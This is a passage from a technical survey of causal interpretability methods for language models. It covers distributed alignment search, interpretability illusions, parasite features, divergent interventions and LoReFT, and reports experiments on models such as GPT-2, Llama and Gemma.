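| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on principal components | Mask on autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, simple questions, Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
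| Position, simple questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter, simple questions, Gemma-2-2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Position, science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent, RAVEL, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, RAVEL, Llama-3.1-8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

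Averaged over layers, DAS did best in every comparison except the one on the digit carried in addition in Gemma-2. The simple questions had only about 100 training examples, so DAS doesn't seem to need much data for them. Autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. Translating an activation into features and back also changes it, even without a swap, unless the autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly, a disadvantage Huang and colleagues had noted in RAVEL. An orthogonal map introduces only rounding errors.

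Neurons and principal components are also orthogonal coordinates, so edits to them obey the same length limit as DAS edits. The advantage of DAS must therefore come from learning its directions from the model's outputs, which is why Mueller and colleagues consider its lead unsurprising. Its lead may mean that concepts really lie along directions other than neurons and principal components. But learning from outputs also makes steering easier, and the IIA scores in MIB include no correction for this like the one in CausalGym.

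Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. At the best layer for the letter, replacing the whole activation gives a perfect score, so an IIA of 97% at that layer is not evidence for a special subspace. Position is a better test because the whole activation mixes position with the letter. For RAVEL, half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the probe swaps, so a probe that never edits would score about 50, compared with the best score of 64 for country in Llama.

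Averaging over layers raises another problem. If a model computes the position halfway through, its early layers should not contain that variable, and a faithful probe should fail there. But Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps succeeded at nearly every layer. A high average may mean that the model keeps the variable for many layers, or that the probe can produce the right output almost anywhere. The best-layer scores avoid this problem, and on some tasks they show much smaller gaps between the methods. For position in the science questions, DAS leads the mask on principal components by only one point in Llama.

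Mueller and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard that scores submissions on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a probe to the test examples. However, the framework allows any invertible map, including non-linear ones, and they hope that more complex maps will find variables that DAS missed. Such a map could outscore DAS just because it has more capacity, so a fair comparison would also need the map's score on an untrained copy of the model.

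## False features that linear and orthogonal probes still find

An orthogonal map limits how far an edit can move an activation along a direction that real inputs never use, but still allows some movement. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this limited movement can be enough to produce a false feature.

### Two unrelated directions in one probe

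A swap along a direction changes the answer only if the direction's value differs between the base and counterfactual runs and changing that value affects the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a probe can take these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is a causally disconnected direction, which distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on anything later in the model. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but never varies on real inputs.

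Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. The base activation is (−1, 0), the counterfactual activation is (1, 0), and the probe has learned the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the edit adds the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value that no input produces, and the output changes. Swapping either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, would not have changed the output.

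Such a probe can get a perfect score. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third. For a base input of 3 and a counterfactual input of 5, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The third coordinate stays the same, but the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5, just as it would if the third coordinate had been swapped instead. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so no score based on outputs can distinguish the two probes.

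### The same effect in GPT-2

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2-small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a text with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads (which gather information from other tokens) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token recording whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but had shown no significant contribution to the task.

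They trained DAS to find a single direction inside this MLP, and a second one in the model's main activation after layer 8. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected. The counterfactual text had the two names in the opposite order. They measured the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one, which averaged about 3.5 (odds of 33 to 1) before any edit. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced this figure. At 100%, the two names would be equally likely on average.

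| What the swap replaces | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Main activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only its disconnected part | 0 | 13.9 |
| Everything at that place | −8 | 123.6 |

Changing the activation along the direction inside the MLP nearly halved the log odds, while replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, although that part does nothing by itself. This matches the two-coordinate example.

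The direction in the main activation looks much more like a faithful feature. It works almost as well without its disconnected part, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other.

The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, so its IIA would have been weak evidence for the direction. Makelov and colleagues still consider the effect large for one component, because three components with the same effect would be enough to change the prediction.

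Testing on held-out sentences did not reveal the problem, even though they used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The illusion was slightly stronger in 100-dimensional subspaces. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even larger effect.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2-XL. Changing the activation along certain directions inside its MLPs could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the directions' disconnected parts, and replacing the whole MLP activation had little effect. They also showed that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact through a small change to one MLP's weights, can often be approximated by an edit along a single direction that relies on a disconnected part. This could explain why causal tracing, as described earlier,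 predicts so poorly where fact editing will work.

### Whether it is really an illusion

Wu, Geiger and several colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply to a paper whose conference version Geiger co-wrote. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a disconnected part does not by itself make a direction unfaithful. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) quote them as interpreting well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

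A direction can be partly disconnected and still be how the model represents a concept. Suppose a model represents a concept along (1, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, but removing it doesn't change the effect of a swap, because the second coordinate varies on real inputs. In contrast, the MLP direction in GPT-2 lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed.

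The argument about latent structure is harder to answer, because one could say that the model represents the concept twice and that the two representations cancel. In the first example, a swap along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second coordinate by 1, while a swap along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the coordinates of their tiny network makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction there is arbitrary. They find cancelling pairs implausible in real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain one.

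The experiment with random weights seems to support the view that these features are false, since a random MLP has no learned structure to find. These directions may well reveal what a model could be made to do, as the reply argues, but a faithful feature has to be part of what the model does without an edit.

### Parasite features

The illusion in GPT-2 requires a direction that is nearly constant on real inputs. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, describes a broader class of false features that can use directions active in ordinary text.

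They define two kinds of direction, both unit vectors. A discriminative direction p separates inputs by some property, such as the subject's gender. For some threshold δ, the activation's component along p is above δ for one class and below −δ for the other. A steering direction q controls an output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. For some threshold σ, the model produces one output whenever the component along q is above σ and the other whenever it is below −σ. A probe has found a parasite feature if it uses p to move activations along q even though the model treats the two independently.

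Independence is hard to define inside a neural network, so they offer two conditions and think either is generally sufficient. The first is that the directions p and q concern unrelated properties of the training data. The second is that moving along p doesn't shift the boundary that q sets. Neither condition requires p to be disconnected or q to be dormant. The model may use q constantly for other inputs, and the edited activation can then resemble one that the model produces normally.

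They then prove that a linear map can turn such a pair into an apparently perfect feature under three conditions. A steering direction must exist, a discriminative direction must exist, and the activations must be sufficiently well separated:

gap / spread > (max + σ) / (2δ)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between the threshold σ and the size of any activation's component along q, "max" is the largest size of that component, and "spread" is the largest difference along p between two inputs of the same class. Also, p and q must not be parallel.

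For example, let p and q be perpendicular. Along p, one class lies between 1 and 1.2 and the other between −1.2 and −1, so the spread is 0.2 and δ can be 0.9. Along q, every activation lies within 0.2 of zero, and σ is 1, so the gap is 0.8. The condition holds, because its left side is 4 and its right side is about 0.67. The map can read along p and write along p + q. A swap between classes then moves the activation by at least 2 along q, which takes it past the threshold. A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.2, which is too little to have an effect.

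The proof also assumes, though the three conditions don't mention it, that the unedited model already gives the algorithm's answers. Otherwise a perfect score is impossible, because swapping an input with itself has no effect. Llama nearly meets this requirement on addition, but no model meets it for a rule linking gender to verb number. In that experiment, the researchers therefore trained the map to leave the odds unchanged when both subjects had the same gender.

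An orthogonal map has to read and write along one direction, such as the diagonal between p and q. Only half of the difference along p then reaches q, so the theorem for rotations requires a wider separation. δ must exceed max + σ, and the spreads along p and q together must be less than twice the gap. The example narrowly fails because its δ of 0.9 is below the required 1.2. If the classes began at ±1.5 instead of ±1, δ could be 1.4 and a rotation would work too. Orthogonality therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

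### Gender, verbs and carried digits

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. It rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible 2-by-2 linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The probe swaps only the first coordinate. The linear step, as trained, adds only three parameters, but it lets the read and write directions differ within a plane.

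In the first experiment, they trained this map on Pythia-1B with a made-up grammar rule in which the verb is singular after a masculine subject ("The man next to the counter") and plural after a feminine one ("The woman next to the counter"). The learned edit made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had some effect but were less consistent.

For two other models, *Parasite Features* reports the strength of the edit as a log odds-ratio, as in CausalGym. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map reached 2.83 and a rotation 2.03. In GPT-2-medium the rotation did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46, so it multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb by about 12. The paper does not explain why the two maps were so similar there. But the model has no such rule, so it is hard to see how the rotation could have found a faithful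 feature.

The second experiment used a hypothesis from the MIB benchmark, unlike the gender rule, which nobody would propose seriously. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it may compute whether the units sum to more than 9 and, if they do, carry a one into the tens. If so, replacing the result of that check with the result from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded, with its best result at layer 20.

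The map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the variable exists and that rotations are too restrictive to find it. The researchers also trained the same kind of map to make the carried digit change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Llama surely doesn't have a separate mechanism that uses the carried digit to add 7, so a map can succeed even when the model has no matching mechanism.

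They also moved test prompts to points across the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both experiments, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The regions where the output changed were separated along the other diagonal. Swapping both of a prompt's coordinates for those of the other class therefore left its answer the same, while swapping only one moved it into a region where the output changed.

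The researchers compared this with ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a feature they consider faithful. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. The discriminative and steering directions could be the same.

Finally, they removed the plane that the map had found for the carried digit by setting the activation's component in it to zero. Llama still got 98.8% of the additions right, compared with 99.1% before. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The learned plane may have mattered slightly more than a random one, but the model could add without it. Llama may still represent the carried digit in another, non-linear way.

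Testing on new vocabulary does not guard against false features either. In another experiment, an edit made the type of noun, entertainment or food, control whether Llama judged sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" to be positive or negative. The edit multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives absent from training.

### Edits that do more than the whole activation

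DAS often changes a model's output more than replacing the entire activation at the same place does, which is odd because DAS replaces only part of that activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether the extra effect comes from the model or from how the probe was trained. Their baseline is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from the counterfactual run and involves no learning.

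For small changes, the effect of swapping along a direction d of length one is approximately

e(d) = (g · d)(d · D)

where D is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the base answer. If one splits the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to g · D, which is the effect of whole-state patching. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the answer back.

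For example, if D = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between D and g has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The concept changes the activation along (1, 0), whose effect is 1, so the halfway direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. In the limiting case where g is perpendicular to D, whole-state patching has no effect but patching along the halfway direction still does, which is Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

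The cross-entropy loss in DAS favours such directions because it keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the intended answer, even after the edit has had as large an effect as a real change of input would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of actually replacing the input.

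When all the pairs in a task contrast the same two answers, the angle θ between D and g predicts the largest possible effect relative to the whole:

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At the median angle of 79.7 degrees, the formula gives about 3.3. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect of a single direction to within a few per cent.

One correction is to replace cross-entropy with the squared difference between the edit's effect and the effect of a real change of input, so that the loss penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. Starting from the same initial directions, this version of DAS ended a median of only 3.0% from its target.

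In earlier layers of the six smallest models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of them, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, though the effect of DAS there was mostly small.

One example is a film review that contains "I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state had 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while patching only the DAS direction had 86%. Holding the model's attention weights at their values from the base run reduced the DAS effect to the same 9%. So the DAS edit had worked mainly by changing how strongly later words attended to "cherished".

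Inside the network, the corrected loss needs a different target. When the target was the effect of changing the whole input, the loss still produced an excess, because a single location usually carries only part of that effect. Changing the target to the effect of patching the whole state at that location removed most of the excess.

These results affect the CausalGym scores described earlier. DAS's published score was typically two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code mixes up the token positions of the base and counterfactual inputs, which matters for 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected this, linear probes and the difference in means rose to nearly the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS remained above it. The published scores for linear probes and the difference in means are therefore probably too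 low.

IIA often doesn't show when DAS shifts the odds more than whole-state patching does, because it measures only whether the answer changed. Once whole-state patching gets every test pair right, DAS cannot score higher.

### Checks for false features

The simplest check is whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring wherever someone reports a learned effect. Their reference is the effect of patching that place alone or the extra effect it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger. If the learned effect exceeds this reference, the excess is not additional evidence for the probe. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, a successful learned edit is no evidence that the model uses that place. The check needs at most five edited runs for each test pair and no further training.

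A useful test of the edits that HyperDAS makes at punctuation would be to replace the entire activation at a quotation mark with the activation at the same mark in the counterfactual prompt. If this has no effect, the model probably doesn't store the attribute there.

However, this check measures only the size of an effect. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the false direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass. Even their faithful direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). The corrected loss has the same limitation. In the example with D = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), swapping along either D or g gives the target effect of 1, so reaching the target can't be used to tell which direction represents the concept.

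The comparison also works best when the predicted answer is the counterfactual input's own answer. In the carry experiment, the prediction is 81, but copying the whole activation from 18 + 11 should push the model towards 29, so a low rate of 81s would not be evidence for or against the probe. The reference can also be too low if the model spreads a concept over three or more parts of the sentence.

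Splitting the learned direction can help when measuring effect size doesn't. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected coordinate leaves a direction that never varies, and the effect disappears. But this requires knowing which directions are disconnected, which one can compute from the weights only in some places, such as inside an MLP. In the main activation after layer 8 of GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction disconnected from all later components. They instead used the directions disconnected from three attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task, but few tasks have been studied closely enough to do this. A parasite feature may also have no disconnected part, since the model can use the subject's gender to choose pronouns even though it doesn't use it to choose verbs.

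Ablation requires no such knowledge. It removes the direction and measures whether the model can still do the task. The model must be able to do the task before the ablation, so this method could not test the gender rule. A large drop in accuracy would show that the model depends on the removed direction, but not that the model uses that direction for the proposed concept.

A small drop in accuracy after ablation is also ambiguous, because language models can compensate for missing parts. In GPT-2's name task, for example, backup heads do much the same job as the main ones. If these take over, ablating even a faithful feature could leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged. *Parasite Features* therefore treats the 98.8% accuracy on addition as strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use the plane.

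## Keeping edited activations among those the model produces

Many false features work by giving the model a value it never has on real inputs. Interchange interventions limit this by inserting only values from the target model's own run on a second text. The probe learns only where to insert them. This restriction helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that the model could produce the edited activation as a whole.

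### Letting the probe learn the values

*ReFT* (2024) introduces a method called LoReFT that takes the DAS edit and drops this restriction. The two edits are

DAS: h_b + Rᵀ(R h_c − R h_b)

LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(W h + b − R h)

DAS and LoReFT both change the activation only within the subspace spanned by the rows of R. DAS sets the activation's coordinates in that subspace to R h_c, where h_c is the activation the model computed on the counterfactual input. LoReFT has no counterfactual input, so it sets them to W h + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned by gradient descent along with R.

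In the earlier example with R = (1, 1)/√2, DAS could only change the base activation (1, 0) to (2, 1), because the counterfactual activation was (0, 3). With W = 0 and b = 10, LoReFT changes it to about (7.6, 6.6). A LoReFT edit can have any length, unlike a DAS edit. W can also store knowledge, such as which country a city is in.

The result is a fine-tuning method, and *ReFT* presents it as one. The table compares it with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to a model's weights. The instruction scores are the percentage of answers GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and the other scores are percentage accuracy. The last two columns give the trained parameters as a percentage of the model's size.

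| Task and model | LoRA | LoReFT | Parameters, LoRA | Parameters, LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700 | 0.026 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Following instructions, Llama-2-7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.125 | 0.004 |

LoReFT scored higher on instruction following than fine-tuning all of Llama-2-7B's weights, which scored 80.9, and it still scored 81.9 when trained on only 1,000 examples. It did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The values LoReFT sets don't have to depend on the input. When W was removed, so that every text received the same values, the arithmetic score fell only from 42.6 to 37.1.

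These experiments edited several tokens and layers, so they don't isolate the effect of learning the values. A memorisation test in *ReFT* comes closer. It set the component along a single direction to a learned constant, at the last token of a prompt and in one layer of LLaMA-7B. The edit has only 4,097 parameters, but for most choices of layer it made the model reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error. The model had probably seen the book in training, because the same kind of edit could make it reproduce at most 128 random tokens. But even 128 random tokens are far more than a single direction is likely to represent about a short prompt. *ReFT* suggests that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways in the model or changing the strength of existing ones, which a probe for interpretation has to avoid.

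Later work mostly treats LoReFT as a steering method. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) adds a strength factor to it, as in plain steering, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a four-direction version as a competitive baseline. HyperSteer also learns the values it adds. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trains a subspace towards target probabilities specified by a program, but still takes the values it inserts from a run on another prompt.

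### Two real activations can make an unreal one

An edit that uses only values from real runs can still combine them in a way the model never produces. Suppose two coordinates of an activation differ by less than 1 on every real input, as in (1, 1) and (3, 3). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 1) with the first coordinate of (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which no real input produces because its coordinates differ by 2.

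Whether this matters depends on the later layers. Suppose the model answers "large" when the following score is positive and "small" otherwise:

(x₂ − 2) + 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1)

On real inputs the last two terms are zero, so the answer depends only on the second coordinate. The scores for (1, 1) and (3, 3) are −1 and 1. Changing the first coordinate of (1, 1) to 3 gives (3, 1), which scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the answer changes to "large". Changing the first coordinate of (3, 3) to 1 gives (1, 3), which scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer changes to "small". Both swaps change the answer as intended, although the model never uses the first coordinate on real inputs.

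In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that such combinations are hard to avoid. Swapping individual coordinates between natural activations is guaranteed to produce another natural activation only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. If the set also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a disc of radius r, for example, swapping a coordinate between two points on the edge can produce a point 1.41r from the centre.

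In DAS, the relevant axes are the rotated ones, so an edit is sure to stay natural only if the rest of the activation can take the same values whatever the value of the concept. Real concepts are rarely that independent. In RAVEL's Iso test, a probe is supposed to change the country of Paris to Japan and leave its language as French, but Japan has no French-speaking city for the model to have learned about. Passing the test therefore requires producing some unnatural combinations.

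Replacing the whole activation ensures that the activation at the edited token is one the model produces, but it can't separate one concept from another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a full replacement alongside every partial swap, the comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

### Measuring the distance from natural activations

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations for the class the edit is supposed to produce. They measured divergence for three techniques: adding the difference between two mean activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. They tested the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third on Alpaca with the price task described earlier.

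Their main measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that one set of activations would have to move to coincide with another. For two sets of N activations it is

EMD = min over pairings of (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥ₍ᵢ₎‖

where hᵢ is a natural activation and ĥ₍ᵢ₎ is the edited activation paired with it. If the natural activations are the numbers 0 and 4 and the edited ones are 1 and 5, the EMD is 1. If the edits turn 0 into 4 and 4 into 0, the EMD is 0, since the set as a whole hasn't changed. This suits interchange interventions, which should move an activation from one natural place to another.

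For all three techniques, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the techniques or their findings wrong. The EMD measures a whole set of edits together, so it can't identify the ones that succeeded for the wrong reason.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not change the output of the later layers. Formally, a change v is in the behavioural null-space of the later computation f if f(x + v) = f(x) for every natural activation x under consideration. Examples include a change along a disconnected direction and, when the later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap that turns that number from 3 into 1, even if the resulting combination is new.

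Divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that recognises class A when a score is positive. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

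max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

which is 0 for all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises this unit to 0.5. The answer changes to A, and this unit alone is responsible. When the same vector changes the other class B activation, the answer also becomes A, but through a unit that class A normally uses. A single edit can therefore succeed for different reasons on different inputs.

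An edit can also work in every context a researcher tries and fail in others. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a class C and a number representing the context. With the edited activation, the network outputs A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without an edit, the network never outputs C when the number is below 1.25. Finding all such cases would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

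Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if someone claims only that a subspace is sufficient to control the model, but it does matter if they claim that the model itself uses the subspace for the concept.

### Pulling edits towards real activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. For each intervention, the hypothesised algorithm determines which values its variables should have after the edit. The researcher collects natural activations in which the variables have those values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. For an edited activation ĥ, the losses are

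L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

L_total = ε·L_CL + L_DAS

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ε is a weight that the researcher chooses. L_CL falls as the edited activation gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction.

In the example with two correlated coordinates, the target for "large" is (3, 3). Swapping only the first coordinate gives (3, 1), for which L_CL is about 1.55. Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 gives (3, 3), for which L_CL is −0.5. Both edits change the answer, so L_DAS is nearly the same for both, but the lower L_CL favours the diagonal swap, which changes the answer through the second coordinate, as a real input would.

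Grant and colleagues tested the combined loss on Boundless DAS with the price task. With a small ε, the EMD fell while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. This suggests that more natural edits were available without reducing accuracy, and that ordinary DAS did not find them because its loss scores only the output.

They also tried a modified CL loss in a synthetic setting where they knew the correct features. This loss compares the edited activation with the target only within the subspaces assigned to the variables, and they used it without L_DAS. Training this way does not reward the probe for changing the network's output, so it does not push the probe towards steering the network. The probe still relies on the hypothesised algorithm for labels, much as an ordinary probe does.

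The synthetic activations had 18 coordinates. One carried a feature with two possible values, another carried a feature with five, and the other 16 were noise. The combinations of feature values gave ten classes. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the classes, then trained the alignment map on eight of them and tested it on a set that included the other two. The EMD along the two feature coordinates was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the modified CL loss. IIA was nearly perfect with both, at 99.7% and 99.9%.

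In a harder test, Grant and colleagues used two groups of four classes, one with its classes close together and one with them further apart, and each group had its own network. They trained an alignment map on one group and applied it to the other, where the CL loss gave a higher IIA than the DAS loss. Across 30 training runs, each 0.01 increase in EMD was associated with a drop in IIA of about 0.34 percentage points on the new group, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. The runs used three different losses, so other differences between the losses may explain part of this relationship. The effect is also small, and a network whose two features lie along known directions is much simpler than a language model.

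### When there is no suitable target

The CL loss needs real activations with the right combination of values. Even in the price task, the dataset contained few of these because prices vary continuously, so Grant and colleagues generated an extra prompt for each intervention. That is possible for prices, but nobody can write a prompt about a real Japanese city whose language is French. Fictional cities might help, though the model may represent them differently from real ones.

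Averaging several real activations doesn't always give a realistic target either. In Grant and colleagues' small network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A, and an edit could match this target exactly and still fail. Using a single real activation as the target would avoid this problem, but that activation would also include details of its text unrelated to the concept.

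The targets come from the hypothesis under test, so the CL loss could help expose a false hypothesis. For example, a researcher might test the made-up rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. The target for "feminine" would be an average of real activations for subjects such as "the woman", after which the model normally uses a singular verb. Edits closer to that target should be less likely to produce the plural verb that the rule predicts. A sharp drop in IIA as ε increases would therefore count against the hypothesis, although the experiments with the CL loss did not include such a test.

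*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead fits a curved surface to the model's activations and makes edits by moving along that surface. This removes the need for a real activation at every point, but the edited activations are only as realistic as the fitted surface. The method also replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't separate the part that carries a concept from the rest.

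### Edits that look natural and are still false

An edited activation can lie among natural ones and still be misleading, because the model may produce activations in that region for unrelated inputs, as can happen with parasite features. Comparing the edited activation with all natural activations would then reveal nothing unusual.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well distance identifies false successes. They used four models, from GPT-2-small to Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing the right pronoun ("he" or "she"). They planted hidden pathways in the models' later layers. The pathways had no effect on any of the benchmark's prompts, but an edit could activate them. If switching the pathways off reversed a successful edit, that edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

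On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations was worse than guessing at picking out false successes. Distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby ones both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5. False successes were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A likely reason is that a small push can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. On the verb task, the AUROC for these measures never exceeded 0.62.

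Liu and Chen also tested a procedure from Grant and colleagues that isolates the unnatural part of an edit and adds it to other natural activations to see whether it changes their outputs. The procedure's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway.

These results cast doubt on automatic checks such as the one in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which score the responses of language models. The check flags an edited activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean, which adjusts for the spread and correlations of the components, is more than 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the edit's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. But a typical sample from a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions is about √4,096 = 64 units from its mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural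 activation with that many dimensions. The second criterion would also catch genuine edits, because they should have large effects too.

The edit's later effects were more informative. Liu and Chen reran each edited model while keeping every later MLP neuron they tracked within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathways made individual neurons behave unusually, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models in a harder version, where each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual. A refined version of the test did better in most cases but still failed on pronouns in Qwen.

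DAS readily learned to use the planted pathways. On pronouns, with the three more visible kinds of pathway, the planted pathways produced more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On verbs, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen designed many of the pathways to push towards the answer that their input already suggested, so the figures show that DAS can use a shortcut when one exists, but they don't measure how often shortcuts exist.

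In GPT-2 with these planted pathways, penalizing unusual activity in later layers lowered DAS's success rate on pronouns from 94–98% to 87–89%. It also reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. When Liu and Chen then barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of those that remained still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty can therefore help DAS find a genuine mechanism when one is available, but a success under the penalty doesn't prove that DAS found one.

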